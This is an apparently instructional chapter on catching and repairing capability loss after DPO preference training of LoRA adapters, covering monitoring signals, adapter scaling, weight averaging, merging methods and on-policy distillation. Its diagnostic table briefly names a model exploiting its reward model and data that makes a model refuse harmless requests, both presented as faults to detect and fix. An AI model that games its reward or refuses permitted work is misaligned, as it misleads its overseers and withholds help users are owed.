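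The true win rate at step 300 could be slightly below 60%, since the standard error is about 1.1 points. This team accepts that because its users would hardly notice the difference between 59% and 60%. A team with a firm target would treat the win rate as strictly as the French score.

If no checkpoint had met both conditions, the team could still have used the table to decide what to do next. If the win rate is still climbing and French is holding steady, the team should train for longer. If French degrades past its limit before the win rate reaches 60%, more steps won't help, and the team has to change the learning rate, the objective or the replay data.

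### Signals to log between tests

Full tests are too slow to run every few steps, but some faster measurements can show when to run one early. TRL logs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Dividing `rewards/chosen` by β gives the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability since training began, so with β = 0.1 a value of −0.5 means a fall of 5. A fall in the rejected answers' log-probability is normal.

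KL divergence is more informative when the team measures it on general prompts that aren't in the training data. Before the run, the team can have the starting model answer 200 such prompts, including some that involve French, code and JSON, and store the answers with their log-probabilities. At each check, the team only has to compute the current model's log-probabilities for the same answers, without generating new text. If the average log-probability of an answer falls from −60 to −66, the estimated divergence of the current model from the starting model is 6 per answer.

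The evidence that KL divergence warns of forgetting is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* disagree about how well it predicts forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six models. All three measured divergence on the new task. Measuring it on general prompts shows directly whether the change has spread to other kinds of request, though a different answer can still be a good one. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, training on mathematics with evolution strategies moved the model's chemistry answers by 0.62, in the same units.

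The loss on held-out SFT examples shows whether the model is losing what SFT taught it. TRL accepts several named evaluation datasets, but its DPO trainer expects all of them to contain preference pairs. To measure the SFT loss there, a team can use the SFT answer as the chosen answer, put any other text in the rejected slot, and read only the chosen answer's log-probability. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* shows a held-out loss called `test/nll` beside the DPO loss. The team should check which data that loss is computed on, because a loss on preference data is a poor measure of retention.

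Measuring answer length and refusal rate requires the model to write answers, so a team might check them every 50 steps on 50 prompts each. Only large shifts will stand out, because a refusal rate of 80% on 50 prompts has a standard error of nearly 6 points. But shifts can be large and fast, as in Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment on refusals. Length can also change late in a run. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that the share of answers that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit was 2.8% at their best checkpoint and 14% at the last one.

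These are reasonable first guesses for what each pattern means:

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence climbs steeply on all prompts in the first 50 steps | The steps are too large | Lower the learning rate |
| It stays low on training prompts but climbs on general ones | The change is spreading where the KL penalty doesn't reach | Add general prompts to the KL term, or replay data |
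| The chosen and rejected answers both become much less likely | Likelihood displacement | Read some new answers. If they are worse, remove pairs with very similar answers or add an SFT loss |
| Answers grow longer while the length-corrected win rate stays flat | The preferences or the reward model favour length | Balance the lengths in the pairs, or correct the reward |
| More answers repeat until they hit the length limit | The run has gone on too long | Use an earlier checkpoint |
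| Refusals of unsafe requests fall | The model is losing its safety training | Stop and run the full safety test, then check the pairs that contain refusals |
| Refusals of harmless requests rise | The data rewards refusing too broadly | Add pairs in which the helpful answer wins |
| The loss on held-out SFT examples rises steadily | The model is losing formats or skills from SFT | Replay SFT examples |
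| The reward rises but an independent judge sees no improvement | The model is exploiting the reward model | Raise β or stop earlier, then fix the reward |
| Entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, drops quickly in a reward run | The model is settling on a few kinds of answer | Raise β or lower the learning rate |

No published experiment has tested this table as a whole, and several patterns have more than one possible cause. For instance, a learning rate that is too high can also raise the SFT loss. The team should therefore change one setting at a time and restart from the same initial model, so that it can compare the two runs at the same win rate.

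None of these signals should end a run by itself. When one moves sharply, the team can run the retention test immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled checkpoint. After the first complete run, the team can plot each signal against the French score to see which ones moved before the French got worse. Those signals are worth an automatic alert in the next run.

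## Repairing a model that has lost ability

When a finished model has lost more of its French ability than the team can accept, the easiest repair is to multiply the adapter's change to the weights by a number s between 0 and 1. This requires testing, but no training or old data.

### Scaling the adapter

Researchers who train all the weights get the same effect by averaging the weights from before and after training. If ΔW = (α/r)BA is the adapter's change, then

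(1 − s)W + s(W + ΔW) = W + sΔW

Setting s = 1 gives the trained model, and s = 0 gives the starting model. The team applies s by multiplying either α or B by it. Multiplying both A and B by s would scale the change by s².

Scaling the adapter down can help because training usually changes the target behaviour more than the old ones. In the earlier rank-1 example, training raised the score of a chatty opening by 4 points on preference prompts and by 1.2 points on a translation request. At s = 0.6, these increases fall to 2.4 and 0.72. If the plain translation led by 1 point before training, it now leads again. The chatty opening still wins on preference prompts where it trailed by less than 2.4 points before training. For small changes, learning grows roughly in proportion to the change and forgetting grows with its square, so at s = 0.7 the model would keep about 70% of its gain and 49% of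 its loss. Real changes may not be small, so the team has to measure both the gain and the loss.

Suppose the team in the earlier DPO example had kept only the adapter from step 750, which won 64.5% of comparisons but had lost 5.5 points of French. A sweep over s might give these invented results:

| s | Win rate | Fall in French |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 0.2 points |
| 0.4 | 58.5% | 0.9 points |
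| 0.6 | 62.0% | 2.0 points |
| 0.8 | 63.5% | 3.5 points |
| 1.0 | 64.5% | 5.5 points |

With a target of 60% and a limit of 3 points, only s = 0.6 qualifies. The team chose s on the monitoring sets, so it then tests this model on the confirmation sets. If the fall on 6,000 new sentences is again 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.4, the upper confidence bound is 2.7 points, which is below the limit, and the model passes.

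Running an adapter at full strength isn't always best, even on the subject it was trained on. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to predict the text of about 17,000 Portuguese oil-drilling reports, then tested the models on questions about such reports at ten adapter strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. Reducing the strength raised the answers' similarity to the reference answers from 68.8% to 71.9% for a Qwen model and from 63.2% to 68.5% for a Llama model. Training on raw text can damage instruction-following, and a weaker adapter may have restored some of it. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers compared all the strengths on the test questions.

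### When the same adapter holds the SFT learning

Scaling down the adapter works badly if the team kept training its SFT adapter on preferences instead of merging it into the model first. W is then the model's weights from before SFT, and the adapter's change is ΔW_SFT + ΔW_pref. Scaling by s = 0.6 removes 40% of both changes, so the model may stop returning JSON before its French recovers.

If the team saved a copy of the SFT adapter, it can average the two adapters instead. Call the saved matrices B₀ and A₀ and the final ones B₁ and A₁. The adapter's change should be

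(1 − s)B₀A₀ + sB₁A₁

The team can store this exactly by joining the two weighted rank-16 adapters into one of rank 32, as described earlier. Averaging A and B separately keeps the rank at 16, but the result differs from the exact one by s(1 − s)(B₁ − B₀)(A₁ − A₀), which is small if preference training barely moved the matrices.

The difference can be large when two adapters come from separate runs. Guerra and colleagues combined an adapter trained on the drilling reports with one trained on questions and answers by adding their A matrices together and their B matrices together, each weighted by the square root of its adapter's share. With equal shares, the product contains half of each adapter's change, but also half of B₁A₂ + B₂A₁, which neither run trained. The combination helped Llama only modestly.

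### Averaging after reward training

Lin and colleagues' study, first published in 2023, is still the fullest test of averaging as a remedy for alignment tax. They ran supervised fine-tuning on OpenLLaMA-3B with public chatbot conversations, then trained all its weights by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

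As the reward rose, scores eventually fell in common sense (measured on the multiple-choice sets ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French to English.

They then tried to reduce the loss in several ways:

- averaging the weights from before and after reward training, at different ratios
- stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- training LoRA adapters instead of all the weights
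- penalising the distance that the weights moved
- penalising changes in the model's predictions, a form of distillation
- averaging the weights repeatedly during training

All of these methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging once at the end gave a better trade-off than nearly every other method, including early stopping. Scaling the last checkpoint is therefore worth trying even for a team that has every checkpoint.

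In the LoRA results, adapters on the MLP matrices alone needed rank 512 to reach a reasonable reward, but rank 16 was enough when the adapters also covered attention. This conflicts with the finding in *LoRA Without Regret* that MLP-only adapters learn just as well. Lin and colleagues don't report scaling their LoRA adapters, so their evidence for averaging comes from training all the weights.

Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with KL penalties, using PPO with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting, but averaging again gave the better trade-off. They couldn't test smaller coefficients fairly because the model collapsed, often by suddenly refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences. They suggest LoRA runs may reach a higher reward than full fine-tuning with PPO because the fully fine-tuned models collapsed before reaching their best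 reward.

Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension, but worse on common sense and translation. The largest replay run used 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, four times the amount of alignment data. That is about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining set (the paper gives 0.03%), so it may have contained too little material for some abilities. Replay aimed at translation might have done better.

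### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after training in only the first eight of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers and kept the trained weights in the rest. Both the reward and the scores on the old abilities improved. The same happened with models trained by DPO and PPO.

Their explanation is that the early layers handle processing that most tasks share, such as representing words. The models from before and after training may recognise the same word by partly different clues, any of which can fail. An averaged model can use both sets of clues, which are unlikely to fail together. Later layers are more specialised, so the clues that help with chat may be useless for translation. Their proof covers a version of this for a simple classifier, not for a language model.

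Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) divides the layers into three parts and gives each its own averaging ratio, while keeping the mean ratio fixed. With a mean of 0.4, for example, the three ratios might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. HMA uses the ratios that make about 2,000 of the trained model's highest-scoring answers most likely, so it needs no data about the old abilities. It did better than a single ratio after rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Dividing the layers into six or nine parts raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension. With LoRA, a team could do the same by giving each group of layers its own scaling factor s.

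One paper recommends a ratio of 0.2 for merging the trained model with the earlier one, and reports that this reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. Under its formula, that ratio keeps only a fifth of the change from training. Other papers define the ratio the opposite way, as the weight on the earlier model, so a team that copied the number could easily apply it to the wrong model. Teams should run their own sweep in any case.

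GPT-4 also compared two DPO models with their HMA versions at 0.2. For Zephyr-7B-β, the win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. For Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5%, with slight gains in reading and translation. Every score improved, though most of the gains are small enough to be noise.

### Later results on averaging

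More recent studies disagree about whether an averaged model can beat both of the models it came from. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged pretrained models with their released chat versions. For the Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the best mixture gave the chat version a weight near 0.5 and scored over 4 points more than the chat version on MMLU-Pro. The mixtures were also better calibrated: their confidence was closer to their accuracy. Post-training had raised the 12B model's calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53.

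But instruction-following got worse and toxic output increased as the pretrained model's share of the average grew. Averaging with a pretrained model also undoes SFT and safety training. A team that wants to repair only the damage from preference training should average with the model from just before that stage.

*CapTrack* found the usual trade-off, in which averaging preserved old abilities but lost new learning. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) reports a similar result for models that handle images and text. It averaged an SFT model with a reward-trained one, varying the SFT share in steps of 25%. As that share rose, scores rose fairly steadily on one mathematics test and fell on the other four tests, and the mixtures mostly scored between the two original models.

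A sweep can also cover more than two models. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes teaching models Wolof with SFT and then applying DPO to 233,804 preference pairs, none of them in Wolof. The best mixture had equal shares of the base, SFT and DPO models. If S is the change from SFT and P the change from DPO, that mixture is

(W + (W + S) + (W + S + P)) / 3 = W + ⅔S + ⅓P

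Averaging the base, SFT and DPO models with equal weights keeps twice as much of the SFT change as of the DPO change. A team with separate SFT and DPO adapters can set the strength of each directly.

Some teams try values of s above 1, which exaggerate the change from training, whereas repairing forgetting means reducing it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which values above 1 speed up alignment. In the Gemma and Qwen experiments on calibration, such values badly damaged the models.

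### Dropping or resolving conflicting changes

Two popular merging methods, DARE and TIES, modify individual weight changes before combining them. DARE sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. TIES keeps only the largest changes, and when two models changed the same weight in opposite directions, it keeps the direction with the larger total change. Suppose SFT raised a weight by 0.03 and a separately trained preference adapter lowered it by 0.01. Adding the changes gives +0.02, but TIES drops the smaller change and keeps +0.03.

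TIES can resolve conflicts only when there are two changes to compare. If a team has already merged its SFT adapter into W, only the preference adapter's change is left, and TIES just removes the small entries from it. Both methods also break the low-rank form, because setting some entries of BA to zero usually produces a matrix that can't be written as the product of two small ones. The team would have to store the result as full weights.

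The evidence gives little reason to accept these drawbacks. TIES had compatibility problems in the experiments with image-and-text models, while plain averaging worked predictably. Plain scaling is the better first choice for a single adapter.

### Merging at every step

In Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, merging takes place during preference training instead of after it. Let τ be the change that SFT made to the pretrained model, and Δθ the step that the optimiser would normally take. Their OnDARE method takes the step

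(1 − a) F(Δθ) + a F(τ)

where F sets a random share of the entries to zero and a is the merging weight. Every step therefore includes a tiny push in the direction that SFT moved the model. The best value of a for the smallest model was 0.0000005. Much larger values made training unstable, and smaller ones lowered the average benchmark score.

They trained all the weights with DPO on about 61,000 pairs. The table gives the change in the average benchmark score, then in the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, compared with ordinary DPO:

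| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +0.6 / −0.16 | +0.2 / −0.33 |
| Averaging once, at the end | −1.2 / +0.02 | −0.2 / −1.65 |
| DARE once, at the end | +0.5 / +0.18 | +0.2 / −1.59 |
| OnDARE, at every step | +1.3 / +1.57 | +1.1 / +0.28 |

OnDARE did best on both measures for Llama. But ordinary DPO had slightly raised the average benchmark score of both models, from 57.7 to 58.0 and from 57.3 to 58.4, so there was little overall forgetting to repair. This may explain why averaging looks much worse here than in the OpenLLaMA experiments.

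When Lu and colleagues merged less often, every 5 to 200 steps, chat quality scores dropped towards those of ordinary DPO, while the benchmark average changed less. Merging at every step therefore seems to matter more for learning the preferences than for preventing forgetting.

Online merging can't repair a finished model, because the team has to choose it before the run. It also needs memory for τ, and it works with LoRA only if the SFT stage used LoRA too. For most adapter runs, scaling after training is simpler and lets the team try different strengths on the same trained model.

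### Using the earlier model as a teacher

If no value of s keeps both French and the preferences, the team can train the damaged model to behave like its earlier self on French prompts. In on-policy distillation, the damaged model is the student and the earlier model is the teacher:

1. The student writes answers to prompts that call for the lost ability.
2. The teacher computes the probability that it would have given to each token of those answers.
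3. The trainer makes tokens more likely if the teacher gave them a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave them a lower one.
4. The student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For each token, the advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Suppose the student opens a translation with small talk 60% of the time and the teacher does so 5% of the time. The advantage of that opening is log(0.05/0.6) = −2.5. If the student assigns the first word of a plain translation a probability of 30% and the teacher assigns it 90%, the advantage is +1.1. When the two models assign the same probabilities, every advantage is zero. Unlike a single reward for the whole answer, these advantages indicate which words to change, and computing them doesn't require correct translations.

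Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a repair of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, which improved its knowledge of them but damaged its instruction-following. They then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts:

| Model | Questions on internal documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
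| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval. The model's knowledge of the documents also improved, although the distillation prompts were unrelated to them. The researchers repaired the mildly damaged model, so the result doesn't show that distillation could restore a model whose IFEval score had fallen to 45%. The damage came from supervised training rather than training on preferences or rewards. Using LoRA didn't prevent the damage, and the model learned less about the documents.

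To repair a model after preference training, a team should use the model from before that training as the teacher for French, code and JSON prompts. It should not use that teacher for general chat, because the preferences were probably meant to change chat answers, and distilling the old ones would undo the training. To protect the new behaviour, the team can also include preference prompts with the preference-trained model as their teacher.

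With LoRA, using two teachers takes little extra memory because they share one set of large weights with the student. If the team merged its SFT adapter into W, the first teacher is the frozen model with the preference adapter off, and the second is the same model with a saved copy of that adapter. The student is the frozen model with another copy of the adapter, which the team continues to train. The code may also be close to what the team already has, since Thinking Machines Lab implements distillation by replacing the reference model in a reward run's KL penalty with the teacher.

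Distillation can also be quick. In a test with rank-128 adapters, a base model took fewer than 10 steps to match a reward-trained teacher in mathematics, compared with 70 steps for the original reward training. However, the student must already produce roughly right answers occasionally. If it never attempts a translation, for example, the teacher has none to reward. A short round of SFT on the teacher's answers can get the student to start attempting the task.

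### Several teachers in released models

Large developers have adopted this repair for models that go through several reward stages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final distillation stage meant to recover skills from the earlier stages. The final model from each earlier stage is the teacher for prompts from that stage's reward training. The student writes only one answer to each prompt because training compares it with the teacher, rather than with a group of the student's other answers as in GRPO.

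*OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for a similar repair of a language model that SFT had taught to recommend products and videos. With reasoning turned on, distillation raised all seven general scores, one from 0.51 to 0.71 and another from 0.62 to 0.77.

Recovering all the lost abilities in one model is harder. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, search, online shopping and instruction following in turn, mainly by reward optimisation. Its search score fell from 45.2 to 14.6 during the shopping stage, then recovered to 33.5 during the last stage without any search training. Its mathematics score fell from 23.3 to 6.0 during the shopping stage and recovered only to 10.2. The researchers compared distillation, fine-tuning on answers from earlier models, and merging, and found that recovering one ability could damage another. Their solution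 is to train separate LoRA adapters with rewards and use a router to choose among them.

### Distillation, ordinary SFT or replay

Distillation isn't always better than simply training on old examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, used SFT to teach Qwen3.5-9B science questions and then the use of software tools. They tried several repairs for the lost science, using rank-16 adapters unless they specified otherwise. These are averages over three runs, in percent:

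| Model | Science | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8 | 53.3 |
| After tool training | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| Repaired by distillation | 62.5 | 68.7 |
| Repaired by SFT | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Repaired by joint training on old and new data | 66.2 | 66.3 |

Ordinary SFT recovered as much science ability as distillation did. Joint training recovered more but made the model slightly worse at tool use. All three repaired models scored higher on science than the original model, so they must have learned some new science as well as recovering what they had lost.

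The choice of teacher also affected how well the model recovered the lost skill and kept the new one. In a single run with a smaller Qwen model, the science score had fallen from 60.0% to 37.9% before the repair. When the teacher was the science-trained model, which was best at science, the science score recovered to 65.5%, but tool use fell from 64.9% to 57.7%. When the teacher was the original model, science reached 61.5% and tool use rose slightly to 66.0%.

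SFT was riskier in a longer sequence of four tasks that trained all the weights. In one task order, using SFT to repair tool use lowered the tool-use score from 70.1% to 56.7%. It also reduced the coding score from 58.7% to zero, because the model stopped writing code in the right format. Distillation left both scores almost unchanged.

SFT can damage a model even when it uses the model's own answers as examples. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers to chat prompts, and its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. Training on these answers should leave the model unchanged on average, but each small batch differs by chance from what the model would usually write. Each update therefore changes the model slightly, so the old answers no longer match what it would write. On-policy distillation avoids this by sampling new answers as the model changes.

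Newer self-distillation methods try to prevent the loss of ability. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give one copy of the model a worked example in its prompt and use it to teach a second copy that doesn't see the example. The second copy learned new tasks better than with SFT and forgot less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a related method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did. SFT on the same teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more than the related method.

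### Choosing a repair

The team should first find out whether the model has lost the ability or only answers in the wrong form, since a better prompt may be enough. It can then try these repairs in order of cost:

| Repair | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the adapter | A few rounds of testing | Some value of s meets both limits |
| Use an earlier checkpoint | Saved adapters | The model reached its target before it lost too much |
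| Distil from the earlier model | Prompts for the lost ability, and a short training run | The new behaviour is valuable, but every scaled version and checkpoint fails a limit |
| Start a fresh run | Time, and a known fault to correct | The damage came early, affects many abilities, or came from bad data or settings |

Scaling and checkpoints work well together. If step 450 narrowly fails the French test, the team can retest that checkpoint at s = 0.8 before falling back to step 300. If the team has good examples of the lost ability, a short joint training run on those examples and the preference data is a reasonable alternative to distillation.

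If an application receives translation requests through a separate menu or interface, it can switch the adapter off for those requests and use the starting model's French. But this doesn't help a user who asks for a translation in the middle of a chat, when the adapter is on.

The team should rerun all its tests after any repair, including those for refusals. If the preference data taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, scaling down the adapter also weakens this behavior, and distilling from the earlier model may bring back unsafe answers that model gave.

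Starting a new run often takes less work than a long series of repairs, because an adapter run is short and the starting weights are intact. It is clearly the better choice if the run used the wrong reference model, the learning rate was too high, or the preference pairs rewarded the unwanted behaviour. The team should correct that fault before restarting, and keep the damaged adapter long enough to compare the two models at the same win rate.
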